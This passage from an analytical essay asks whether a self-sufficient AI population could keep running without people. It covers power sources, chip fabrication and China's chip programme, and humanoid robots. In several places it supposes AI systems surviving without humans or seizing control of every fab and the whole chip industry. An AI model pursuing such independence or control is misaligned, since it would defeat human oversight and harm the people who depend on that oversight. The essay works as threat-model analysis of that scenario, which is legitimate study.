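A nuclear reactor would remove the need for a pipeline, because it typically runs for 18 to 24 months before refuelling and stores far more energy than any other on-site source. But the site would need trained operators, enriched fuel from one of a few suppliers, and a reliable way to keep the core cool after a shutdown. Reactors also take years to build, so a company in xAI's position would gain little from one in the short run.

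### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power needs no fuel and has few moving parts, but the installation has to be large. Suppose a site draws a steady 100 megawatts, including cooling, and is sunny enough that panels average 25% of their rated output over the year. Suppose also that the panels can power the site directly for eight hours a day and that batteries cover the other sixteen, returning 90% of the energy put into them.

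| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used directly | 100 MW × 8 hours | 800 MWh a day |
| Energy from batteries | 100 MW × 16 hours | 1,600 MWh a day |
| Energy to charge the batteries | 1,600 ÷ 0.9 | 1,780 MWh a day |
| Total the panels must supply | 800 + 1,780 | 2,580 MWh a day |
| Output of 1 MW of panels | 24 hours × 0.25 | 6 MWh a day |
| Panels needed | 2,580 ÷ 6 | 430 MW |

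That is about 720,000 panels of 600 watts each, on roughly nine square kilometres of land. The batteries would fill about 400 containers holding four megawatt-hours each. The IEA estimated that an off-grid gas site would need 130 to 170 megawatts of capacity to meet the same demand.

The estimate covers only an average day. If midwinter output fell to half the yearly average, the site would need twice as many panels. Three days of very heavy cloud could require 7,200 megawatt-hours of batteries, more than four times the estimate for an average day. Builders of solar-powered sites usually keep some gas or diesel for such days, so the fuel problem would remain on a smaller scale.

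AI systems could also do less when the sun isn't shining. A site that ran for only eight hours a day would need about 130 megawatts of panels and very little storage, but its chips would sit idle two-thirds of the time. This makes no commercial sense while accelerators cost so much, although AI systems trying to survive without people might accept it.

The closest working example is a data centre off Shanghai, built by the Chinese company Highlander. Teague and colleagues say it gets more than 95% of its power from an offshore wind farm and the rest from the grid. The data centre is only partly underwater. When it began operating in May 2026, it was using 2.3 megawatts out of a planned 24.

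A neglected solar field would also lose output gradually, much as Natick lost servers, because panels often last 25 years or more and fail one at a time. Inverters, which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current, tend to fail sooner, and batteries wear out after perhaps 15 years. Even so, if AI Impacts is right that accelerators survive for five to seven years, most of the power system would outlast them, so AI systems that already had a large solar site would probably not run out of electricity first.

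### Data centres in orbit

A satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, and the sunlight there is about 36% stronger than the standard used to rate panels on the ground. A 100-megawatt site in orbit would need panels rated at only about 74 megawatts on the ground, and almost no storage. It would need no fuel for its computers, no land and no grid. Google announced its own attempt, Project Suncatcher, in late 2025. RoboticsTomorrow describes it as a "moonshot" to run machine learning in space, and Google said it hoped to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027.

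Cooling is harder in space than on Earth because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. A satellite has to radiate the heat from large panels, and at ordinary chip-coolant temperatures it needs roughly 1,000 square metres of panel per megawatt. Radiation in space also causes errors in the chips.

Repair is the larger difficulty. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assigns each type of component a yearly failure rate, then calculates the hours of robot time and kilograms of spare parts the failures would require. It treats these rates as design inputs that test flights may change considerably, and its service times leave out the wait for new parts from Earth.

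The alternative is to leave broken machines in place, as Microsoft did at Orkney. That would work well for satellites if accelerators in orbit failed as rarely as Natick's servers did. At the failure rates IBM saw on the ground, a satellite without repairs would lose a large part of its computing power within a year or two. An orbital data centre would not need a pipeline or a power company, but it would depend on rockets and on replacement chips from fabs on Earth.

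## Making AI chips, and China's attempt to do it alone

A sealed container on the seabed and a satellite with its own solar panels would eventually run out of working accelerators, and replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive map of the industry behind AI, shows 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the supply. China has been trying for more than a decade to build the chip part of this chain at home, and its progress gives some idea of how hard this would be for AI systems.

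### From quartz to circuit board

Refiners turn crude silicon into a gas, distil it, and turn the purified gas back into solid polysilicon with less than about one foreign atom per billion. Wafer makers melt the polysilicon, dip a seed crystal into it and pull the seed out slowly, so that the silicon freezes onto it as one large crystal, called an ingot. They saw the ingot into wafers 30 centimetres across and polish them almost perfectly flat.

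A fab then builds chips on the wafer in layers. A deposition machine lays down a thin film, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine shines the layer's pattern onto the resist. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine removes film from the areas left uncovered. Other machines polish the surface and measure the result. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times, for a total of more than a thousand steps.

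With so many steps, even tiny error rates add up. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one die in a thousand, only 37% of the dies (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) would survive. For 90% to survive, each step could ruin only about one die in ten thousand. Chipmakers call the share of dies that work the yield, and process engineers spend much of their time raising it.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of eight or more memory dies joined by thousands of vertical wires. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 85% of the HBM market, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026). The American company Micron has the rest.

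In packaging, TSMC places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a slab of silicon with very fine wiring, then mounts the slab on a base. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes almost all of the insulating film used in these bases. Machines test each die before packaging, when a bad one is still cheap to discard, and test the finished package again. Contract manufacturers then solder the package to a circuit board.

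The times in this table are typical ones:

| Step | Leading firms | Time | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | Wacker (Germany), Hemlock (US) | Several days per batch | Run the reactors and collect the silicon |
| Ingots and wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco (Japan) | A few weeks | Load crucibles, start crystals, inspect wafers |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | Three to four months | Repair and adjust machines, trace defects |
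| Memory stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) | About six months | The same, plus setting up the stacking machines |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Several weeks | Set up machines, inspect joints |
| Testing | Advantest (Japan) and Teradyne (US), which make the testers | Hours to days | Write test programs, diagnose failures |
| Boards and servers | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan) | Days to weeks | Assemble parts, connect cables and pipes |

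Making a chip takes about six months from blank wafer to shipping, including the ten weeks Epoch AI gives for the time between fab and shipping. According to Globaia, four companies make most of the fabs' equipment other than EUV machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

For the finest layers, chipmakers use EUV lithography, and only ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, sells the machines. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

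w = k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus onto the wafer, and k depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light. The best of these, called immersion machines, have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. If k is 0.3, they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. With the same k, EUV machines that use 13.5-nanometre light and have an NA of 0.33 can print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

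Making that light is difficult. The machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a 200,000°C plasma that gives off EUV light (Reuters, *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*, 2025). Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the machine has to keep the light in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, which take months to produce. Even very good EUV mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so about 2% is left after eleven reflections (0.7¹¹), and the light source has to be very powerful to compensate. The machine also has to move the wafer quickly while lining up each layer with the ones below to within a few nanometres.

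ASML had a working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2001. The company told Reuters that it then took nearly two decades and billions of euros before the technology produced commercial chips in 2019. A machine costs around $250 million, and the most advanced weigh 180 tons.

Nobody else has managed it because it takes many kinds of expertise, spread across ASML's suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML has more than 5,000 subcontractors and quotes a Chinese industry figure who calls the company "merely the integrator". A rival would need its own equivalents of Zeiss, the supplier of high-power lasers and many others. Taking a machine apart would show the shape of its mirrors but not how to polish them.

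### What people do in a fab

Leading fabs are already highly automated. Carriers on ceiling rails move sealed boxes of wafers between machines, software routes each box, and people rarely touch a wafer. Chipmakers publish no standard measure of automation, but investment per job is a rough proxy. NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* reports that the first phase of Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla are building in Texas, will cost $16.8 billion and create at least 3,000 jobs. That is about $5.6 million per job. TSMC planned about 6,000 jobs for its first three Arizona fabs and employs more than 80,000 people in total.

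Chip fabs employ people largely because their machines drift and break. Technicians clean the chambers and replace worn pumps and seals. Engineers look for patterns in the defects and adjust the settings, and equipment suppliers keep their own specialists near the big fabs. In the *Asterisk* interview with Cotra and Lee, Lee guesses that machines already do most of the routine work, and that a fab needs people with very specific knowledge who will come in at night when something fails.

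He also doubts that replacing them would make a fab much faster, and wonders why it would be hugely profitable if it didn't. Cotra answers that AI companies need many more fabs, and expects there to be economic pressure to build them. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects that moving expertise to new places is the harder part.

### Restarting the fabs without their workers

Lee's main argument is about tacit knowledge, the skill that people have but nobody has written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a specific problem.

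Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on this work before then, because automating it is profitable. Cotra also argues that AI systems might become so good at learning that they could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

AI systems would have to train on the work itself while the workers were still around. Fab machines already record huge amounts of sensor data, which should help. But logs of pressures and temperatures leave out much of what technicians do by hand, and the training data will contain few examples of rare faults.

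Trial and error is slow in a fab. If a wafer takes three or four months, an AI system that waits for finished chips gets only three or four rounds of results a year. Engineers get round this by running short sections of the process, which can take days, and by trying different settings on many wafers at once. AI systems could do the same, and might learn more from each result. But a thousand steps with several settings each have far too many combinations to search blindly, so Cotra's second reply seems to depend on AI systems understanding the physics well enough to rule out most of them in advance.

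TSMC's experience in Arizona offers some evidence of how quickly new people can learn an existing process. The company planned to reach full production at its first fab there in 2024. *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) reported that mass production would slip to 2025, and that TSMC's chairman might have to fly in engineers from Taiwan. Fortune (2024) described a shortage of staff who could install the advanced equipment, and trouble over safety and management. TSMC also delayed its second fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028.

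The fab then worked well. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan* reports that TSMC's US president gave that figure in October 2024, about a year after the worst of the staffing problems. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance, says the wafers were still being flown to Taiwan for packaging in May 2026.

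This suggests that know-how can move to a new site in a few years when experienced people are there to teach it. It is weak evidence about Lee's scenario, in which the teachers are gone, because TSMC was copying a process it already ran at home and could call Taiwan when something went wrong. Much of the delay also came from building the fab and installing its machines, which AI systems would have to do to add more fabs.

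### China's chip programme

China has had less help than Arizona. In 2019 the United States restricted sales to Huawei, the electronics company at the centre of the programme, and in 2022 it extended its controls to the whole Chinese chip industry. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. But China has plenty of engineers, a large manufacturing economy and a government that treats self-sufficiency in chips as a top priority.

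China also has money. Its latest national chip fund holds $47.5 billion, according to Goujon and colleagues, and is only part of what the country spends. For comparison, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts TSMC's total investment over five years at $150 billion, enough to build two generations of chip production, and calculates that NVIDIA's 2025 earnings could cover three years of that investment. If fabs cost so little compared with the chips they make, money is probably not the main limit for China or for a large AI company.

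Huawei designs accelerators called Ascend, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes them with a 7-nanometre process. "7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of technology that TSMC reached in 2018. SMIC reached it without EUV machines, but CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes this to DUV machines that China had bought from ASML and stockpiled before the restrictions. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024.

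SMIC's output is still small. Goujon and colleagues estimate that TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times what Huawei and SMIC have at 7 nanometres. They estimate that China could make enough logic dies in 2027 for about 1.2 million Ascend chips in the most pessimistic case and more than 6 million in the most optimistic, which assumes that half the dies work and half the capacity goes to AI. NVIDIA shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the four quarters through the third quarter of 2025.

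A 50% yield counts as optimistic partly because the dies are so large. Suppose defects land at random and 90% of one-square-centimetre dies work. For dies of eight square centimetres, close to the largest a lithography machine can print in one piece, the yield would be only 43% (0.9⁸). A process that is good enough for phone chips can therefore produce mostly defective accelerators.

Even so, Chinese chips are selling. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, cites estimates by the research firm IDC that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, compared with NVIDIA's 678,000.

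Memory may now hold China back more than logic does. The United States bans sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, and *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company yet made it in volume. Huawei ships its own HBM but has not named the source. Inc. Russia cites a Reuters report that the shortage has pushed the price of one model of Huawei's Ascend AI chip above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM, the memory that HBM is built from, is only two to three years behind the leaders in conventional chips, so the main difficulty seems to be stacking and joining the dies.

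Chinese companies have made quick progress with the machines that etch and deposit films. Goujon and colleagues found that sales by the top five Chinese toolmakers grew 36% a year, while the leading foreign companies' sales in China shrank 3% a year. Foreign companies still have about three-quarters of that market.

Lithography is much further behind. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts China's output at five DUV machines a year and ASML's at 130. China's are immersion machines from a little-known state company in Shanghai, which plans to make about 20 more in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). They still need testing, and analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that a machine for mass production has to stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of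 wafers, which a handful of early machines can't show.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

China's attempt to copy EUV is the most useful part of the experiment because it shows how a determined state deals with tacit knowledge. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not made working chips. Its main weakness was the optics, since the team couldn't get mirrors like Zeiss's. It also relied on parts from older ASML machines and restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon.

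Retired ASML engineers worked on the prototype under false names. People with knowledge of the project told Reuters that it would have been nearly impossible without these engineers, which supports Lee's view of how much knowledge is in people's heads. But the laboratory also recovers some of that knowledge from machines, by having about 100 recent graduates take lithography components apart and put them back together while a camera at each desk films the work. If AI systems are trained to do the job, as Cotra expects, the training might start with recordings like these.

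Estimates of when China will succeed differ partly because some refer to producing working chips and others to building a commercially viable machine. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a commercially viable machine within a decade. China could make a few chips in 2030 and still be years from making them cheaply.

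The most recent public claim comes from Langdao Silex, a start-up in Shanghai, which showed an EUV light source in the autumn of 2026 that it says produces more than 15 watts. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* compares this with the 250-watt sources that ASML introduced in 2018 and 2019. The real gap is probably larger than this factor of 17, because Langdao seems to have measured the light at the plasma, before some of it is lost on the way to the rest of the machine.

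### How AI systems' position would differ

China's record suggests that practical experience takes longer to acquire than money or designs. Progress has been fastest where Chinese companies could sell many machines and improve them in working fabs. It has been slowest in lithography, where a single mirror takes months to make and a machine has to be tested on thousands of wafers. AI systems that think much faster than people would still have to wait for the mirrors to be made and the machines to be tested.

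China's fabs also depend on foreign companies to service their machines. Goujon and colleagues describe the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress that would press allied countries to stop their companies from repairing restricted machines in China or selling spare parts for them. They expect that the machines would degrade and eventually fail without this support. AI systems that took over every existing fab would therefore have to replace the suppliers' technicians and parts factories as well as the fabs' own staff.

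AI systems could have an easier time than China in other ways. Export controls keep China away from the best machines and the people who make them, while an American AI company can buy from ASML and pay for training. AI systems that gained control of the industry would have the original machines and ASML's own files, so they wouldn't need to reverse-engineer anything. China also has to compete with NVIDIA and TSMC, whose products keep improving, whereas AI systems that only needed to keep running could use a slow machine that wasted most of its wafers. And if AI systems became far better engineers than people, as Cotra thinks they may, China's timetable would be a poor guide to theirs.

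China's programme is still unfinished, even though its task is in some respects easier than full closure. China has a huge supply of skilled workers and can assign a hundred graduates to take parts apart, whereas AI systems without people would need capable robots for that. China also still imports equipment. It accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, mostly for DUV machines, but an AI population on its own would have no one to buy from.

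### Terafab

Cotra expects AI companies to buy or build any part of the AI production stack that falls behind. The most ambitious attempt so far is Terafab, a plan by SpaceX and Tesla to make, package and test logic and memory chips at one site in Grimes County, Texas. The chips would go into Tesla's humanoid robots and self-driving taxis, and into data centres on Earth and in orbit. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) puts the eventual investment at $55 billion to $119 billion, and reports that gas generators will supply the power.

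Construction of the first phase began in October 2026. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026), a Russian news report from late November, has photographs of new buildings going up. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, hopes for a test chip from a smaller plant in Austin in the second quarter of 2027 and volume production at Terafab in the second half of 2028. He called the dates "very aggressive", and TSMC's delays in Arizona suggest he is right.

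Terafab would combine several steps of chipmaking in one facility, but most of the knowledge and equipment would come from established suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) lists Intel as the source of the manufacturing process and ASML as the source of the EUV machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron will supply most of the other equipment. If Terafab works, Musk's companies will depend less on TSMC but about as much as before on ASML.

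### Making AI chips without EUV

AI systems could avoid the EUV problem by making older kinds of chip. The 43-nanometre limit applies to a single DUV exposure. A fab can print finer patterns by splitting one layer into several exposures, with extra etching and deposition in between. SMIC uses this technique, called multiple patterning, to reach 7 nanometres. It adds steps, and each extra exposure can misalign the patterns, so yields tend to fall.

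The resulting chips can still be very good. NVIDIA's A100, which AI companies used to train many of the large models of the early 2020s, came from a 7-nanometre process without EUV. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), from 2015, used a much older 28-nanometre process. The manufacturers' figures allow a rough comparison with the H100, which does need EUV:

| | Google TPU v1 | NVIDIA A100 | NVIDIA H100 |
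|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 28 nm | 7 nm | 4 nm, with EUV |
| 8-bit operations per second | 92 trillion | 624 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| Rated power | 75 W | 400 W | 700 W |
| Operations per second per watt | 1.2 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Data from memory per second | 34 GB | 1,555 GB | 3,350 GB |

By this measure, the A100 uses 1.8 times as much energy as the H100 for the same arithmetic, and the TPU uses 2.3 times as much. The difference in speed is larger, since it would take about three A100s or 22 TPUs to match one H100. The TPU, the oldest of the three, is even further behind in memory speed, which matters because a language model has to read its parameters from memory again and again as it writes. Matching one H100's memory speed would take about 100 TPUs. Much of that gap comes from the TPU's ordinary memory, and HBM doesn't strictly require EUV either, so a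 new 28-nanometre chip with HBM could do much better.

Comparisons of whole systems show a similar gap in energy use. Goujon and colleagues report that Huawei's Ascend 910C system needs 2.5 times as much energy as an NVIDIA Blackwell-generation system for the same computing power. At that rate, matching a 100-megawatt NVIDIA site would take 250 megawatts, and the solar panels needed to run it would increase from 430 megawatts to about 1,075. Individual Ascend chips are also slower. Hart (2026) reports in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* that the 910C runs language models at an estimated 60% to 70% of an H100's speed.

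Huawei hopes to narrow the gap through design. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) describes its "Logic Folding" technique, which shortens signal paths across a chip. The company expects its chips to have about the same transistor density by 2031 as those made with a 1.4-nanometre process, although that alone wouldn't make them as efficient.

AI systems that control many power stations could probably tolerate using two or three times as much energy. Making several times as many chips might be harder, since each one has to go through a fab. These fabs would still need immersion DUV machines, which only ASML and Nikon sell in quantity, along with photoresist, pure gases and the rest of the supply chain.

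Going back further would make the machines simpler but the chips much worse. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to C × V², where C is its capacitance, or how much charge it holds per volt, and V is the voltage. Between the 180-nanometre processes of around 2000 and the 28-nanometre process of the first TPU, capacitance fell about sixfold and voltage halved, so the energy per operation fell about 24-fold. A 180-nanometre accelerator would therefore use roughly 55 times as much energy as an H100 for the same arithmetic. Doing the work of a 100-megawatt data centre of H100s would take about 5.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

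## The humanoid robots of 2025 and 2026

Mines, fabs, power stations and data centres all need people who can walk to a machine and fix it. AI systems could do without those people only if robots had a similar range of skills. Robot arms have welded cars for decades, but each one repeats a few programmed movements in a workspace engineers arranged around it. A humanoid robot, with roughly human arms and proportions, is meant to be able to use the same doors, ladders and tools as a person.

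### From camera image to movement

Most of the new robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into motor commands. Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026) describes one such system, the three-layer Helix-02 from the Californian company Figure AI.

The slowest layer is a model pretrained on images and text from the internet, much like the models behind chatbots. Seven to nine times a second, it uses camera images and the instruction to determine what the robot should do next, such as pick up a particular parcel. A faster layer turns this into joint movements 200 times a second, and a third handles balance and walking. The layers are separate because a model large enough to interpret the instruction would be too slow to catch a slipping parcel. All three run on chips inside the robot,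 so it can work without a network connection.

Figure trained the original Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperation, in which people steer robots remotely. The recordings pair what the robot saw with what the operator made it do, and training adjusts the model until its commands resemble the operator's. The balance layer learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and replaced 109,000 lines of handwritten code. Figure needed only eight hours of carefully chosen demonstrations to teach the robots to sort parcels.

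Developers also train robots in simulation, where a computer can run huge numbers of attempts in seconds. This works well for acrobatics but less well for unpredictable places. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* cites what Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot performs a practised routine perfectly until it encounters an obstacle such as a kerb or a small child.

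General language models can now control robots too. OpenAI's Astra was not designed to do this, but it taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and its camera. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026) reports that, by one measure, language models' ability to control robots doubles every two months. If AI systems keep improving at anything like that rate, they will soon surpass this year's demonstrations.

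### What the robots have managed

In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its robots sorting parcels. A robot had to find the barcode on each parcel and place the parcel barcode-down on a conveyor belt. Figure planned an eight-hour test but let it run for 200 hours. The World of Chinese reports that the robots sorted nearly 250,000 parcels, or one every 2.9 seconds, while people take about three seconds per parcel. Particle.news' *Figure AI Says F.03 Humanoids Completed 200‑Hour Sorting Run* describes a separate ten-hour race in which an intern beat a robot by a few hundred parcels.

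Figure says nobody steered the robots. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* explains that the system resets itself when a robot gets stuck, and that a robot with a fault can leave for maintenance while another takes its place. But the test took place in Figure's own building, and the belt kept bringing the same parcels back. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* notes that viewers could see the robots drop bags and misjudge their grip. Figure doesn't seem to have published an error rate, which makes the speed hard to interpret.

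Results at customers' sites vary. The Beijing start-up Robot Era had put hundreds of robots into Chinese logistics centres by late May, and they were reportedly 90% as efficient as human sorters. According to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026), UBTech, another Chinese maker, put its own robots at only 50%. It is aiming for 80% by 2027. Gadget Review's *Chinese Factories Rush to Deploy Half-Speed Robot Workers To Do Human Jobs* reports that UBTech's Walker S2 needs a fresh battery every two to three hours, and that someone has to change its hands when it switches between certain tasks.

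Household chores are more varied than parcels. Figure is paying people a billion dollars over a year to film themselves doing chores. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that the robots' success rate at chores had risen sixfold about a month into the project. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the original rate was 17% or less.

All of this is better evidence than the usual short videos. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a video might show the one success in a hundred attempts. In *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, a camera maker told The Standard that most of the humanoids on show are either remotely operated by people or do only very specific chores.

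### Brains or bodies

In their interview, Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids aren't more useful. Cotra leans towards thinking the robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, agrees with her.

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robot hardware is already good enough, because people can do skilled work with very crude hands, and that robots lack only a competent controller. The evidence is mainly historical. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and operators have since used remote-controlled machines to build structures underwater and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch.

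Some statistical evidence also suggests that the trouble lies in training. Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation (handling objects) were trained with about 1% of the computing power used for the largest AI models in other fields. Many of these robot models came from companies that also train much larger models, so those companies could have used more computing power. Epoch AI concluded, partly from talking to robotics experts, that the main shortage is data, though it thinks hardware may also play a role. Its survey stops in July 2025.

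Language models could learn from the internet, but hardly anyone had recorded the forces and joint angles of ordinary work that robots need to learn from. Notebookcheck, summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that the industry has about 500,000 hours of real-world data and may need 100 million. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years by paying people to track their own movements. But according to The Economist's *China is spending big on training*, recordings of people are far less useful than recordings of robots, because human limbs move differently from robots' limbs.

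Robots at work could produce the data. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record 100 million hours in 500 days, but much of it would be repetitive and so less valuable. Asimov, a start-up in San Francisco, gathers data by sending out cleaners covered in sensors. It cleans a home free the first time and charges for later visits.

Lee thinks the robots' bodies are far behind too. People use thousands of touch receptors in their skin to grip an object just hard enough to hold it without crushing it. In the interview, Clara Collier summarised a related argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that nobody has sensors that can record the signals behind human dexterity. If Brooks is right, filming more chores won't teach robots the tasks that depend on touch. Collier also gave the usual reply, that robots can use different sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make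 up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

According to Hindustan Times, the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. But Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, says they can't match the sensitivity of human hands, which can easily find a single grain of sand by touch.

The people in Binder's historical examples had some sense of touch, which weakens the argument a little. Many early manipulators were mechanical linkages that passed some resistance back to the operator's hands, and someone wearing a split hook can feel the pull of the cable. Companies also used remote control mostly where a person couldn't go, so they could accept slow work. AI systems operating without people might accept it too.

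A training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, provides a more direct test, because people there steer modern humanoids with headsets and handheld controllers. Khaleej Times' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), the Reuters investigation, reports that a novice might get one usable movement in 300 attempts and an experienced trainer one in 50. A person controls the robot in both cases, so human-level intelligence doesn't immediately make these robots competent. But practice alone made the trainers six times better, and some of the failures may come from the headsets and controllers. The industry executives and researchers Reuters interviewed mostly blamed the robots' lack of intelligence.

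Cotra and Binder seem to be right that control currently limits the range of jobs robots can do. But better control would not make batteries last longer or stop motors wearing out, and Lee's case is stronger on those points.

### How fast factories could build them

AI systems that could control a robot perfectly would still need enough robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimated how many robots of each type factories made in 2025 and how fast production was growing:

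| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't do much useful work.

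They also asked what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to replace most manual workers. For comparison, they looked at wartime production. American production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before demand surged in the Second World War, and 2.8-fold a year once it had. Synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, but the industry still took four years to build. In the cases they considered most comparable, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. Similar growth from the end of 2027 would bring humanoid production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

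Building new factories causes the first delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if funding is not a constraint. In Western countries, it usually takes two years or more, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

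The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so each major joint needs a gearbox to trade speed for force. Denain and Rivière count six planetary gearboxes, the type that suits load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows, in a fairly simple humanoid. World production therefore sets these limits:

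3 million planetary gearboxes a year ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 robots a year

2 million cycloidal gearboxes a year ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 robots a year

This is about 30 times the 2025 output of humanoids, but it assumes that no other industry gets any of these gearboxes. Cameras, batteries and bearings are much less scarce. Gearboxes are much easier to make than chips, since the tolerances are in micrometres and the factory doesn't need a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

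Allowing for both factories and gearboxes, they conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These figures assume that human engineers, managers and workers run everything, and mostly ignore robots building robots. A self-sufficient AI population would have to run the same factories without people.

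Production has grown quickly since the study. Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint reported in Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas*. In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) predicted more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times as many as in 2025. At that rate, production doubles roughly every seven months.

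The counts are rough. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from one research firm, 22,000 from Counterpoint and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Even the highest figure is far below the gearbox limit. New factories may open faster than Denain and Rivière assumed, since a Beijing plant with an initial target of 10,000 robots a year went from planning to production in four months.

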